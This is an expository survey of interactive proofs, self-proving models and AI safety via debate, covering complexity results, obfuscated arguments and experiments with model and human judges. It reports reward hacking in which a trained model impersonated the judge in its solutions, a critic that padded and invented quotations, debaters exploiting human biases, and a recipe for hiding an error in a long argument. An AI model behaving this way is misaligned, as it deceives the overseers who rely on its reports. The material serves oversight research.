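Until recently, interactive proofs had little practical use in checking automated reasoning. Couillard and colleagues attribute this to the standard honest prover, which tries every possibility even when a good solver would find a shortcut. They looked for a solver whose shortcuts a prover could also use.

Couillard and colleagues chose a solver based on *binary decision diagrams*, which are flowcharts that test one variable at a time to find out whether a formula is true, with repeated parts merged. These diagrams can also represent polynomials. The researchers found that the polynomials an honest prover needs already appear as intermediate steps when the solver combines two diagrams. The prover therefore gets them with almost no extra computation and only has to evaluate them at the verifier's random inputs.

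The solver blic decides quantified Boolean formulas. On 172 false formulas from a 2022 competition, with a limit of ten minutes each, it solved 96, while three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87. Running the prover took about 2.8 times as long as computing the answer. The probability of accepting a wrong answer never exceeded 10⁻⁸·⁹, or about one in 800 million, and repeating the check would square that probability.

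The researchers also compared blic with PGBDDQ, a solver of the same type that writes out a full proof, on formulas about a domino-placement game. These are the results for the largest false formula.

| | blic, interactive | PGBDDQ, written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and proving | 25 seconds | 4,827 seconds |
| Data sent to the verifier or exchanged with it | 133 MiB | 7,468 MiB |
| Checking | 0.99 seconds | 5,464 seconds |

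Part of the difference in speed comes from the programming languages, since PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and blic is written in C++. PGBDDQ also writes its proofs as plain text, which makes them larger. But the choice of language alone is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 5,000 in checking time.

Czerner and colleagues extended the method to *model checking*, which tests whether every possible execution of a system, such as a digital circuit, meets a specification. In runs of up to 15 minutes, their verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and the error probability stayed below one in 3.9 million. On average, their tool took 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker that provides no such proof. The verifier also has to read a list of the solver's operations. This list is usually much shorter than the computation itself, but it can be exponentially long in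 the worst case.

These tools work because their provers reuse the structure that makes the diagrams small. Couillard and colleagues left open whether modern SAT solvers could produce interactive proofs with as little computation. The 200-terabyte refutation came from solvers of that kind, so their method offers no quick replacement for that refutation.

### Models that prove their own answers

A language model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about the question at hand. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training a *self-proving model*, which both answers a question and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The model's success rate is an average over questions, but the verifier's soundness holds for every question, meaning that any model has only a small probability of getting it to accept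 a wrong answer.

"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" describes two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of an honest prover convincing the verifier. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model generates its own attempts and learns from those the verifier accepts. The paper classifies the first as process supervision and the second as outcome supervision.

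The researchers tested transcript learning on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. This one was small, with about 6 million parameters, and had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove the answer. *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Paradise, 2026), gives the example of 92 and 78, whose greatest common divisor is 2. The proof is the pair −11 and 13. The verifier checks that 2 divides both numbers and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2.

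| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Without intermediate steps, it gave a correct answer but no valid proof for 38.5% of the questions, so a missing proof usually didn't mean the answer was wrong. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor. The model also proved some answers for which the algorithm needs more steps than the training examples showed, so it did more than repeat the steps it had seen.

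This is a modest test of the idea. The proof is a single message and the verifier asks no questions, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to write short certificates, but not that it can learn to answer random challenges. Greatest common divisors are also easy to compute, so the verifier could have found the answers itself.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) gives language-model agents a task with real interaction. An agent has to compute a sum over at least 2²⁸⁸ assignments, far too many to list, and then prove the result by sum-check. Each term is a product of small tables that each involve only a few variables, so an agent can succeed by finding and using this structure.

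Training language models on verifier feedback has become common. Paradise traces a closely related method to the open model Tülu 3 in November 2024 and to several other projects in 2025, but adds that the verifiers have "rarely been provably sound". A typical verifier might compare a final number with an answer key or run a few tests on a program. A model can pass such a check with a wrong answer, and training then rewards it for that answer.

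A provably sound verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which most everyday questions lack. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained models as verifiers, and these could in principle handle such questions. But a trained verifier's reliability has to be tested by experiment, whereas the bound of 4/17 follows from counting the roots of a polynomial.

### Every step can look right

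The dishonest exchange about five solutions shows that grading reasoning one step at a time can miss a lie. A local grader shown any one of the three rounds would find the sum correct and approve it. The false polynomial, 2 + 2X − X², looks as reasonable as the true one, 2 + X − X². Checking all three rounds this way would not help, because the lie becomes visible only when the verifier compares the last value with its own calculation.

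In sum-check, the verifier makes the prover commit to an answer, picks a question that the prover could not have predicted, and checks that what follows is consistent with that answer. The verifier can be much weaker than the prover because it doesn't need to judge whether a message is plausible, compute the correct polynomial, or explain why the formula has four solutions.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) borrows the structure of a prover and a verifier for language models, but changes the verifier's job to checking that each claim is valid and follows from the exchange so far. It measures how well the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and does not claim formal soundness. An empirical measure is the right standard here, since a persuasive false step could pass every check.

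*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes. In sum-check, a person can easily avoid these mistakes by leaving the arithmetic to a small trusted program, but nobody has such a program for deciding whether a legal argument or a research plan is sound.

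Random questions are also less effective for checking ordinary arguments. They work on a false polynomial because it is wrong almost everywhere, but a long argument may be wrong in just one place, like the refutation with a single bad line, and random questions will probably miss it. The questioner then has to know where to look, and a weak verifier may need a second strong system to point out the flaw.

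## Debate between two AI systems

Debate sets a second strong AI system against the first and rewards it for pointing out flaws. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. It has five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
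4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

The systems play this game many times during training and learn from the verdicts. Afterwards they can answer questions without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. There are many other arguments about both places, but the debate follows a single path through them because each statement has to answer the one before, and a debater who gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii loses.

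The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, training systems to win debates should also train them to be honest. The claim is a theorem for an idealized judge, but experiments are needed to test whether it holds for human judges.

### From direct answers to PSPACE

The theorem again models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm V. It assumes that both debaters always make the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. The judge can then settle harder questions as the debate gets longer.

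| Statements | Form of the claim | Class | Similar kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | V(x) | P | A model copies the judge's answers |
| One | ∃y V(x, y) | NP | A model earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer |
| Two | ∃y ∀z V(x, y, z) | Σ₂P | One model answers and another objects |
| Polynomially many | ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … V(x, y₁, y₂, …) | PSPACE | A full debate |

The proof for the last row matches each statement to a quantifier, as in the earlier game with a formula. Every question in PSPACE can take the form shown there. Let Eve argue for "yes" and Adam for "no". Eve's first statement is y₁, Adam's reply is y₂, and so on. When they have finished, the judge runs V once on the question and all the statements, and Eve wins if V accepts.

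If the true answer is "yes", some y₁ makes the rest of the claim true, and Eve states that y₁. The rest begins with "for all y₂", so it stays true whatever Adam replies. Eve can keep the claim true in the same way at each of her turns, so V accepts at the end. If the true answer is "no", the claim that remains is false whichever y₁ Eve states. Because it begins with "for all", it has at least one counterexample, which Adam states. He does the same at each of his turns, so V rejects at the end. The player defending the right answer therefore has a winning strategy.

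PSPACE is also the upper limit for debates of this length, as it is for any game with polynomially many moves. Debate therefore reaches the same class as interactive proofs with one prover. It needs no random numbers and no translation into polynomials, but it does need a second debater as strong as the first.

### A debate about one chess move

Suppose Eve claims that, in the endgame that baffled Regan, the quiet king move to g2 forces mate within 99 moves, and the judge knows only the rules of chess.

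Adam takes Black and they play on. The judge checks that each move is legal and, after at most 99 moves by White and 98 by Black, looks at the board. If Black is in checkmate, Eve wins the debate; otherwise, Adam wins. If Eve had made the same claim for any other first move, Adam would have had a defense.

The judge only has to look at the line on the board and doesn't need to understand the king move. That line is evidence only because Adam chose the replies and was trying to refute Eve; the same 197 moves would prove nothing if she had written them all herself.

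The strength of this evidence depends on how well Adam plays. Suppose Eve's claim is false, but at each of his 98 turns Adam has only one move that avoids a forced loss for Black. If he finds the right move 99% of the time, the probability that he finds it on all 98 turns is 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37%. In the other 63% of debates, the judge sees a legal game that ends in checkmate and accepts a false claim. Eve can also lose a debate about a true claim by making one mistake.

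The judge also needs the debate to end. If a game may last longer than a limit of, say, 100 moves, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater claim that the game can't be decided in time. That debater then tries to survive for 100 moves, while the opponent tries to win sooner. The result shows the judge whether the admission of ignorance was justified.

### When play is not optimal

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2020 that without the assumption of optimal play, the judge can only settle problems in NP. The transcript is then an ordinary certificate, which can settle a question only if it proves the answer by itself. For harder problems, the judge has to trust that training produced debaters who rarely miss a refutation.

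Hubinger asked the same question about other ways of training AI systems with human help. He treated the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, assumed that training works perfectly, and looked for the largest complexity class whose problems the trained model would always answer correctly.

| Proposal | How it works | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies a person | P |
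| Debate | Two models argue before a person | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modeling | Trained models help a person evaluate the next one | PSPACE |
| Amplification | The model imitates a person who can consult the model | PSPACE, later raised to EXPTIME |
| Market making | One model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction | EXPTIME |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question their opponents about earlier statements | NEXP |
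| Amplification or market making with pointers | The person can refer to objects too large to read | R |

NEXP is the version of NP with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. R contains every decision problem that an algorithm can solve, however long it takes. The classes in the table are lower limits, so a later proof could raise them.

Amplification shows how a person with little time can get the correct result of a long computation without anyone checking all of it. The person carries out one step and asks the model for the result of the rest. If the model's answers match the person's at every stage, including the last, where the result is obvious, they must all be correct.

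One critic replied that we can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P, at least not on large inputs, so no real model will reach the optimum that these proofs assume. The critic concluded that arguments about the optimum don't show that a real model is safe. Hubinger largely agreed, but did not think this counted against the proposals. He thought they needed further guarantees that hold even when a model doesn't reach the optimum.

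Another reader compared the proofs to convergence proofs for learning algorithms, which give some reason to trust a method even though practical training doesn't meet their conditions. The reader also noted that complexity classes are a poor model of a person's limits. People can solve any instance of satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, if it has fewer than ten clauses, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though multiplication is in P.

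The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which proposal is best. A proposal that reaches R depends on perfect training for nearly everything it achieves, and the person can check very little of it.

### Reading a few bits of a long debate

Even a polynomial-length debate may be too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

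Suppose the question is what a circuit with s gates outputs on a known input. Eve writes down the value of every gate. Adam either accepts her list or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then Eve's values for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. If Eve's output is wrong, at least one value in her list doesn't follow from its gate's inputs, so Adam can always find a gate to name.

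The same trick would help with the trillion-line refutation with a single bad line. Adam names the line, which takes 40 bits, and the judge checks three clauses.

The trick also shortens the PSPACE debate. Eve writes out the run of V on all the statements and Adam points to a mistake, so the judge doesn't have to run V. Because V has a polynomial-size circuit, the judge reads only O(log n) bits. Conversely, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any problem a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an added polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

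No judge can do much better. Each bit a judge reads can determine where to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look in fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, ℓ must therefore be at least about log₂ n. Letting the judge use randomness and err up to a third of the time reduces this minimum by at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a million-bit input requires around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That estimate is closer to the minimum than to what their method guarantees. If V has a trillion gates, the method guarantees that 43 bits are enough, which is still very few.

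Reading 43 bits may take a person a minute, but someone still has to write out a trillion gate values and find the wrong one. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show whether an honest debater with limited computing power could do this.

### Learning from the judge's verdicts

The proofs also assume that the debaters know how the judge will decide, but during training they have to work this out from earlier verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat this as a learning problem. In each round, a Proposer answers a new question, a Responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one it follows, and nobody tells them the correct answers.

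In one example, the debaters don't know the answer to one special question. They know that the answer to every other question is "no", but for each of these the Proposer must choose between two arguments, and only one will convince the judge if the Responder objects. Earlier rounds give no clue about which argument will work.

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake here, because a single verdict reveals the answer to the special question. A Proposer facing an opponent can't guarantee winning more than half the rounds on average, since it has to guess on every new ordinary question. But a Proposer that ignores past verdicts and flips a coin whenever the special question comes up can also guarantee winning half the rounds on average. If the special question comes up in every round, this Proposer gives the wrong answer half the time.

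The example is somewhat artificial, because a Proposer who remembered the verdict would do as well as the cooperating pair. It shows that debaters can pursue the usual goal optimally without learning the truth, but it doesn't show that opponents always fail to learn it.

A more worrying result from Lechner and colleagues is that each wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes. For every number d greater than 1, there is a problem on which the best deterministic cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 20 and one wrong verdict in every hundred rounds, dk is a fifth of all rounds. A randomized strategy can always keep the average number of mistakes to at most 16dk. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, k wrong labels lead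 to little more than k mistakes once k is large.

Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power will set advanced AI apart from people. No physical machine is likely to solve worst-case NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-complete ones. When an AI system appears to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An AI's advantage would then be mostly knowledge that people lack.

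This makes the chess debate a less typical example, though it doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, and Irving and colleagues never expected real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. A chess player can prove a move is good by playing it out, but a system that has learned from millions of cases that a protein folds in a certain way may have no argument that ends in something a novice can check.

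### Six pixels

The first experiment with debate used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels and used it as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image. The honest one named the correct digit, the liar named another, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could fake a pixel. A search program chose the pixels for both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move.

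| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar must name a digit first | Honest wins if the liar need not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the third column, the honest side gets credit for an image only if it beats all nine possible lies. Making the liar commit to a digit matters a great deal, because an uncommitted liar can adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed. The remaining successful lies mostly involve the digits 8 and 9. For instance, the judge easily mistakes a 4 for a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only the pixels that form the digit, so an honest debater could not show that part of a 9 was missing.

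This setup comes close to optimal play, but the pixels are facts that neither side can dispute. Arguments in words are harder to judge.

### Language models as judges

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters and found smaller and less consistent gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that when the text is hidden from the judge, some of the benefit may come from debaters quoting it rather than from better checking.

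Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a judge that could see everything. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

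Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a critic that is no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones has little to add.

Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect in these tests. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which each added round lets a judge settle questions from a higher complexity class. However, nobody had trained these models to debate, and they may not have used the extra rounds well.

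Training debaters seems to help judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first work to show that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) found the same when an evolutionary search improved the debaters' prompts, but called this "relatively weak evidence" about debate under optimal play.

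*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative training experiment so far. The researchers trained a model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They had the correct answers but did not give them to the judge.

When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The impersonations disappeared, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

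| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Two percentage points is a small gain. The stability matters more, because without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also cheated. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think that without such limits, the critic will fool the judge by default. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply then made the judge more accurate, so an extra round can help when the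 models train for it and the judge is very weak.

Training a critic to convince the judge of the truth was also hard. The critic learned to judge solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the fixed judge to the right verdict. A debater may therefore know the right answer but be unable to convince the judge of it.

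### People as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might judge arguments by whether they already agreed with the conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people. They chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

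Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy version, where a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate was clearly better at correcting false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges in the same study gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more correct answers it could overturn.

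Style can also sway people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. Manipulative techniques such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

A trained debater would learn to exploit any such weakness. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate for this reason. Random errors tend to cancel out over many debates, but debaters can steer toward a mistake that people make reliably. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but can make matters worse if the jurors share a bias.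 Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in panels of seven model judges. Discussion improved accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel contained different models, but not when it consisted of copies of one model.

### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Chess offers a way to test weak judges against much stronger advisers, because an engine can show afterwards who was right. In one informal game, a beginner played against a chess program with the help of three stronger players. One adviser wanted the beginner to win, and the other two secretly wanted the beginner to lose. They discussed every important move in a group chat over about two and a half hours.

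The beginner won without working out whom to trust. At the end, the beginner thought it 70% likely that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The honest adviser once supported a queen move that would have been a mistake. A dishonest adviser called it a plot to get the queen trapped, and the beginner made another move. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but everyone found this suspicious and the beginner declined.

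The dishonest advisers had also given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust. A single game is weak evidence, and the beginner might have won without any advisers. In *AI debate*, a simpler online version of the test, players read a debate about a position and guess which of the two advisers is truthful.

A weak player who distrusts every adviser loses the benefit of good advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* describes an experiment at tournaments in Lebanon in 2023. Players estimated who was ahead in 20 positions, then saw an adviser's estimate and could change their own. One adviser, an international master, judged 75% of the positions correctly. The weakest players lost the most by ignoring good advice. None of the advisers was trying to deceive them, so the experiment measures the harm from too little trust but not from too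 much.

In a later game with dishonest advisers, the gap in skill was wider and the dishonest side seemed to have a much greater advantage. The advisers could rarely explain more than a move or two ahead, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good suggestions. With enough time, they could have played out the disputed lines on a second board, as Eve and Adam did with the king move, and shown the beginner the final position.

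## Debate when the honest side has limited computing power

Playing out a disputed line on a second board helps only if the honest adviser finds the right moves. Irving and colleagues could assume this in their proof that debate reaches PSPACE because they gave both debaters unlimited computing power. To defend a true claim, Eve must always find a statement that keeps the rest of the claim true, which can be as hard as solving the original problem. For example, in n × n chess with a polynomial limit on the length of games, no polynomial-time player can always find a winning move unless P = PSPACE.

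Lying may be much cheaper. If the honest side can't find the mistake in an argument, the liar doesn't have to solve anything.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

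The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number from the same challenge as RSA-896. The dishonest side claims it is prime and argues that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest side knows that at least one of these two statements is false, because fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. For instance, if 187 were prime, 2¹⁸⁶ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 187, but it leaves 174. Identifying a false statement is much harder. A debater who could always do so could find a factor of RSA-2048 by halving the range about 1,024 times.

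Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. But they also give a general recipe. Suppose Eve wants to prove a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither side can evaluate and both consider 50% likely, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

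The first of these is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false. Eve can defend the first statement in the same way by choosing another such statement B and claiming "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both new statements are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. Each time she splits every statement like this, the argument doubles in length but still contains only one error.

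| Rounds of splitting | Steps in the argument | False steps | Chance that a given step is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 99.9999% |

After ten rounds, each step is very likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly false. A local grader who checks 50 steps at random has about a 5% chance of finding the error. Adam can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

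A dishonest Adam could make the same complaint about a sound argument with 1,024 steps. In both cases, the judge hears one debater say the argument is probably fine and the other say it probably contains an error, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Rejecting all long arguments would not help much, because honest ones can be long too. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of each argument had been written out.

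Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP whose verifier may use random numbers and make occasional errors. Debate would then do little more than check certificates.

### Human judgment as an oracle

One remedy is to make Eve write out her whole argument before Adam replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out what this can achieve. The paper models human judgment as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions such as "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?" A computation may consult the oracle at any step.

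The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say, which they learned to do in training. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only those take up human time.

The oracle is a black box because nobody has a formula for human judgment. Sum-check needs such a formula, so it doesn't work here. With some oracles, IP = PSPACE is false. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works with every oracle (it *relativizes*) because it only checks an ordinary step of the computation.

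They give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Eve carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her predictions of human judgments.
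2. Adam names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on, and asks a person if it involves human judgment. Eve wins if the step is correct.

Suppose Eve's transcript has 5,000 lines, and on line 2,310 she accepts a study that people would consider clearly flawed. Adam carries out the same instructions, disagrees with her at that line, and points to it. A person then has to assess only that study.

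If the computation takes T steps, an honest Eve runs it once. An honest Adam also runs it once and looks for Eve's first wrong line. Each needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called *doubly efficient* because the honest debater and the judge are both fast. Obfuscation fails here because Adam can evaluate every step Eve is allowed to write.

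The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The result also covers questions where Eve has to come up with a plan. She writes down the plan and a justification, which together act as a certificate, and the debate is about whether the certificate passes the check.

People often disagree, so the paper also covers an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. Eve might predict that 75% of people would call a study flawed. If Adam objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Eve wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

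Many small errors in such predictions could add up, so the theorem requires that if no prediction is off by more than δ, the probability of a "yes" at the end changes by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows as K² but does not depend on T. It can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers even when K is 1, so a practical version would need much better constants.

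Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. Later work addresses this problem with a single prover.

### Knowledge without a transcript

The theorem applies only to computations that a person could check by reading the whole transcript, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a very capable AI system might carry out an efficient computation that has no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length. Tacit judgment corresponds to this kind of computation in the model.

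For example, a chess network that plays well without searching chooses a move in a fraction of a second. A patient person could check every multiplication, but this would only prove that the network chose the move, not that the move is good. To prove to a novice that the move is good, Eve needs an argument about chess, and the only general one is the exponentially large tree of replies.

Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. The expert relies on concepts that have worked in the past, and may have no other argument for them.

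Even when a complete transcript exists, it may take too long to write. To defend a large program this way, Eve would have to document how and why every piece of it works. Explaining only the parts that Adam questions would take much less work, but then she can again hide an error by splitting her claims into parts that neither side can evaluate.

### Asking for estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Eve reveal her argument gradually but no longer ask Adam to find the flaw. Eve is the *prover* and Adam the *estimator*. Each debate goes as follows:

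1. Eve answers the question, and Adam estimates the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Eve bets that his estimate is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Adam gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If these probabilities imply a different estimate for the original claim, Eve wins or loses her bet accordingly.
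4. Eve chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with Adam's estimate for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges the claim that remains, which settles the final bet.

Eve also earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Adam's first estimate. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Eve who eventually catches Adam in an inconsistency gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

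The false claim F shows why obfuscation stops working. Eve splits it into "A" and "A implies F". If Adam had to attack one of them, he would pick the true one half the time. Instead, he can now say that each is 50% likely to be true and that they are never both true. These estimates still imply that F is false, as he said at the start, so Eve gains nothing from a comparison of his answers. If she continues with A, she can gain only by knowing whether A is true, which she doesn't know.

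*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing code crammed into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are, so a reviewer can reasonably doubt it without naming a bug.

An honest Eve has a different problem because Adam can spread his doubts over a true argument. Suppose her conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and they all are. Adam says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Eve can win very little by exposing him.

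The theorem therefore requires Eve's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This has to hold for every ε and however the errors are related. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims is stable only if ρ is at least 100. (The paper's first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the authors found and fixed it in the version of July 2026.)

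Let d be the number of times Eve splits a claim. The theorem has two parts:

- If Eve knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Adam does.
- If Eve answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, Adam has a strategy that holds her average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. He can make η as small as he likes by doing more work.

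Eve therefore gets the highest reward by answering truthfully. The second part doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can't make lying advantageous, but Eve may be unable to defend a true claim without a stable argument for it.

Adam's work is comparable to Eve's only if she splits each claim into very few parts. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Adam's strategy with an algorithm that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a fairly compact strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.

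Adam also needs roughly the same knowledge as Eve. Irving said in reply to a reader that if Eve were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments Adam could not answer.

Barnes praised the theory but did not think it solved the examples in *Debate update*. The original problem was to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and this protocol rejects both if they are unstable. She also thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscation would not work for arbitrary claims. It is still unknown how often the problem comes up in practice, since the evidence comes from a limited set of physics debates.

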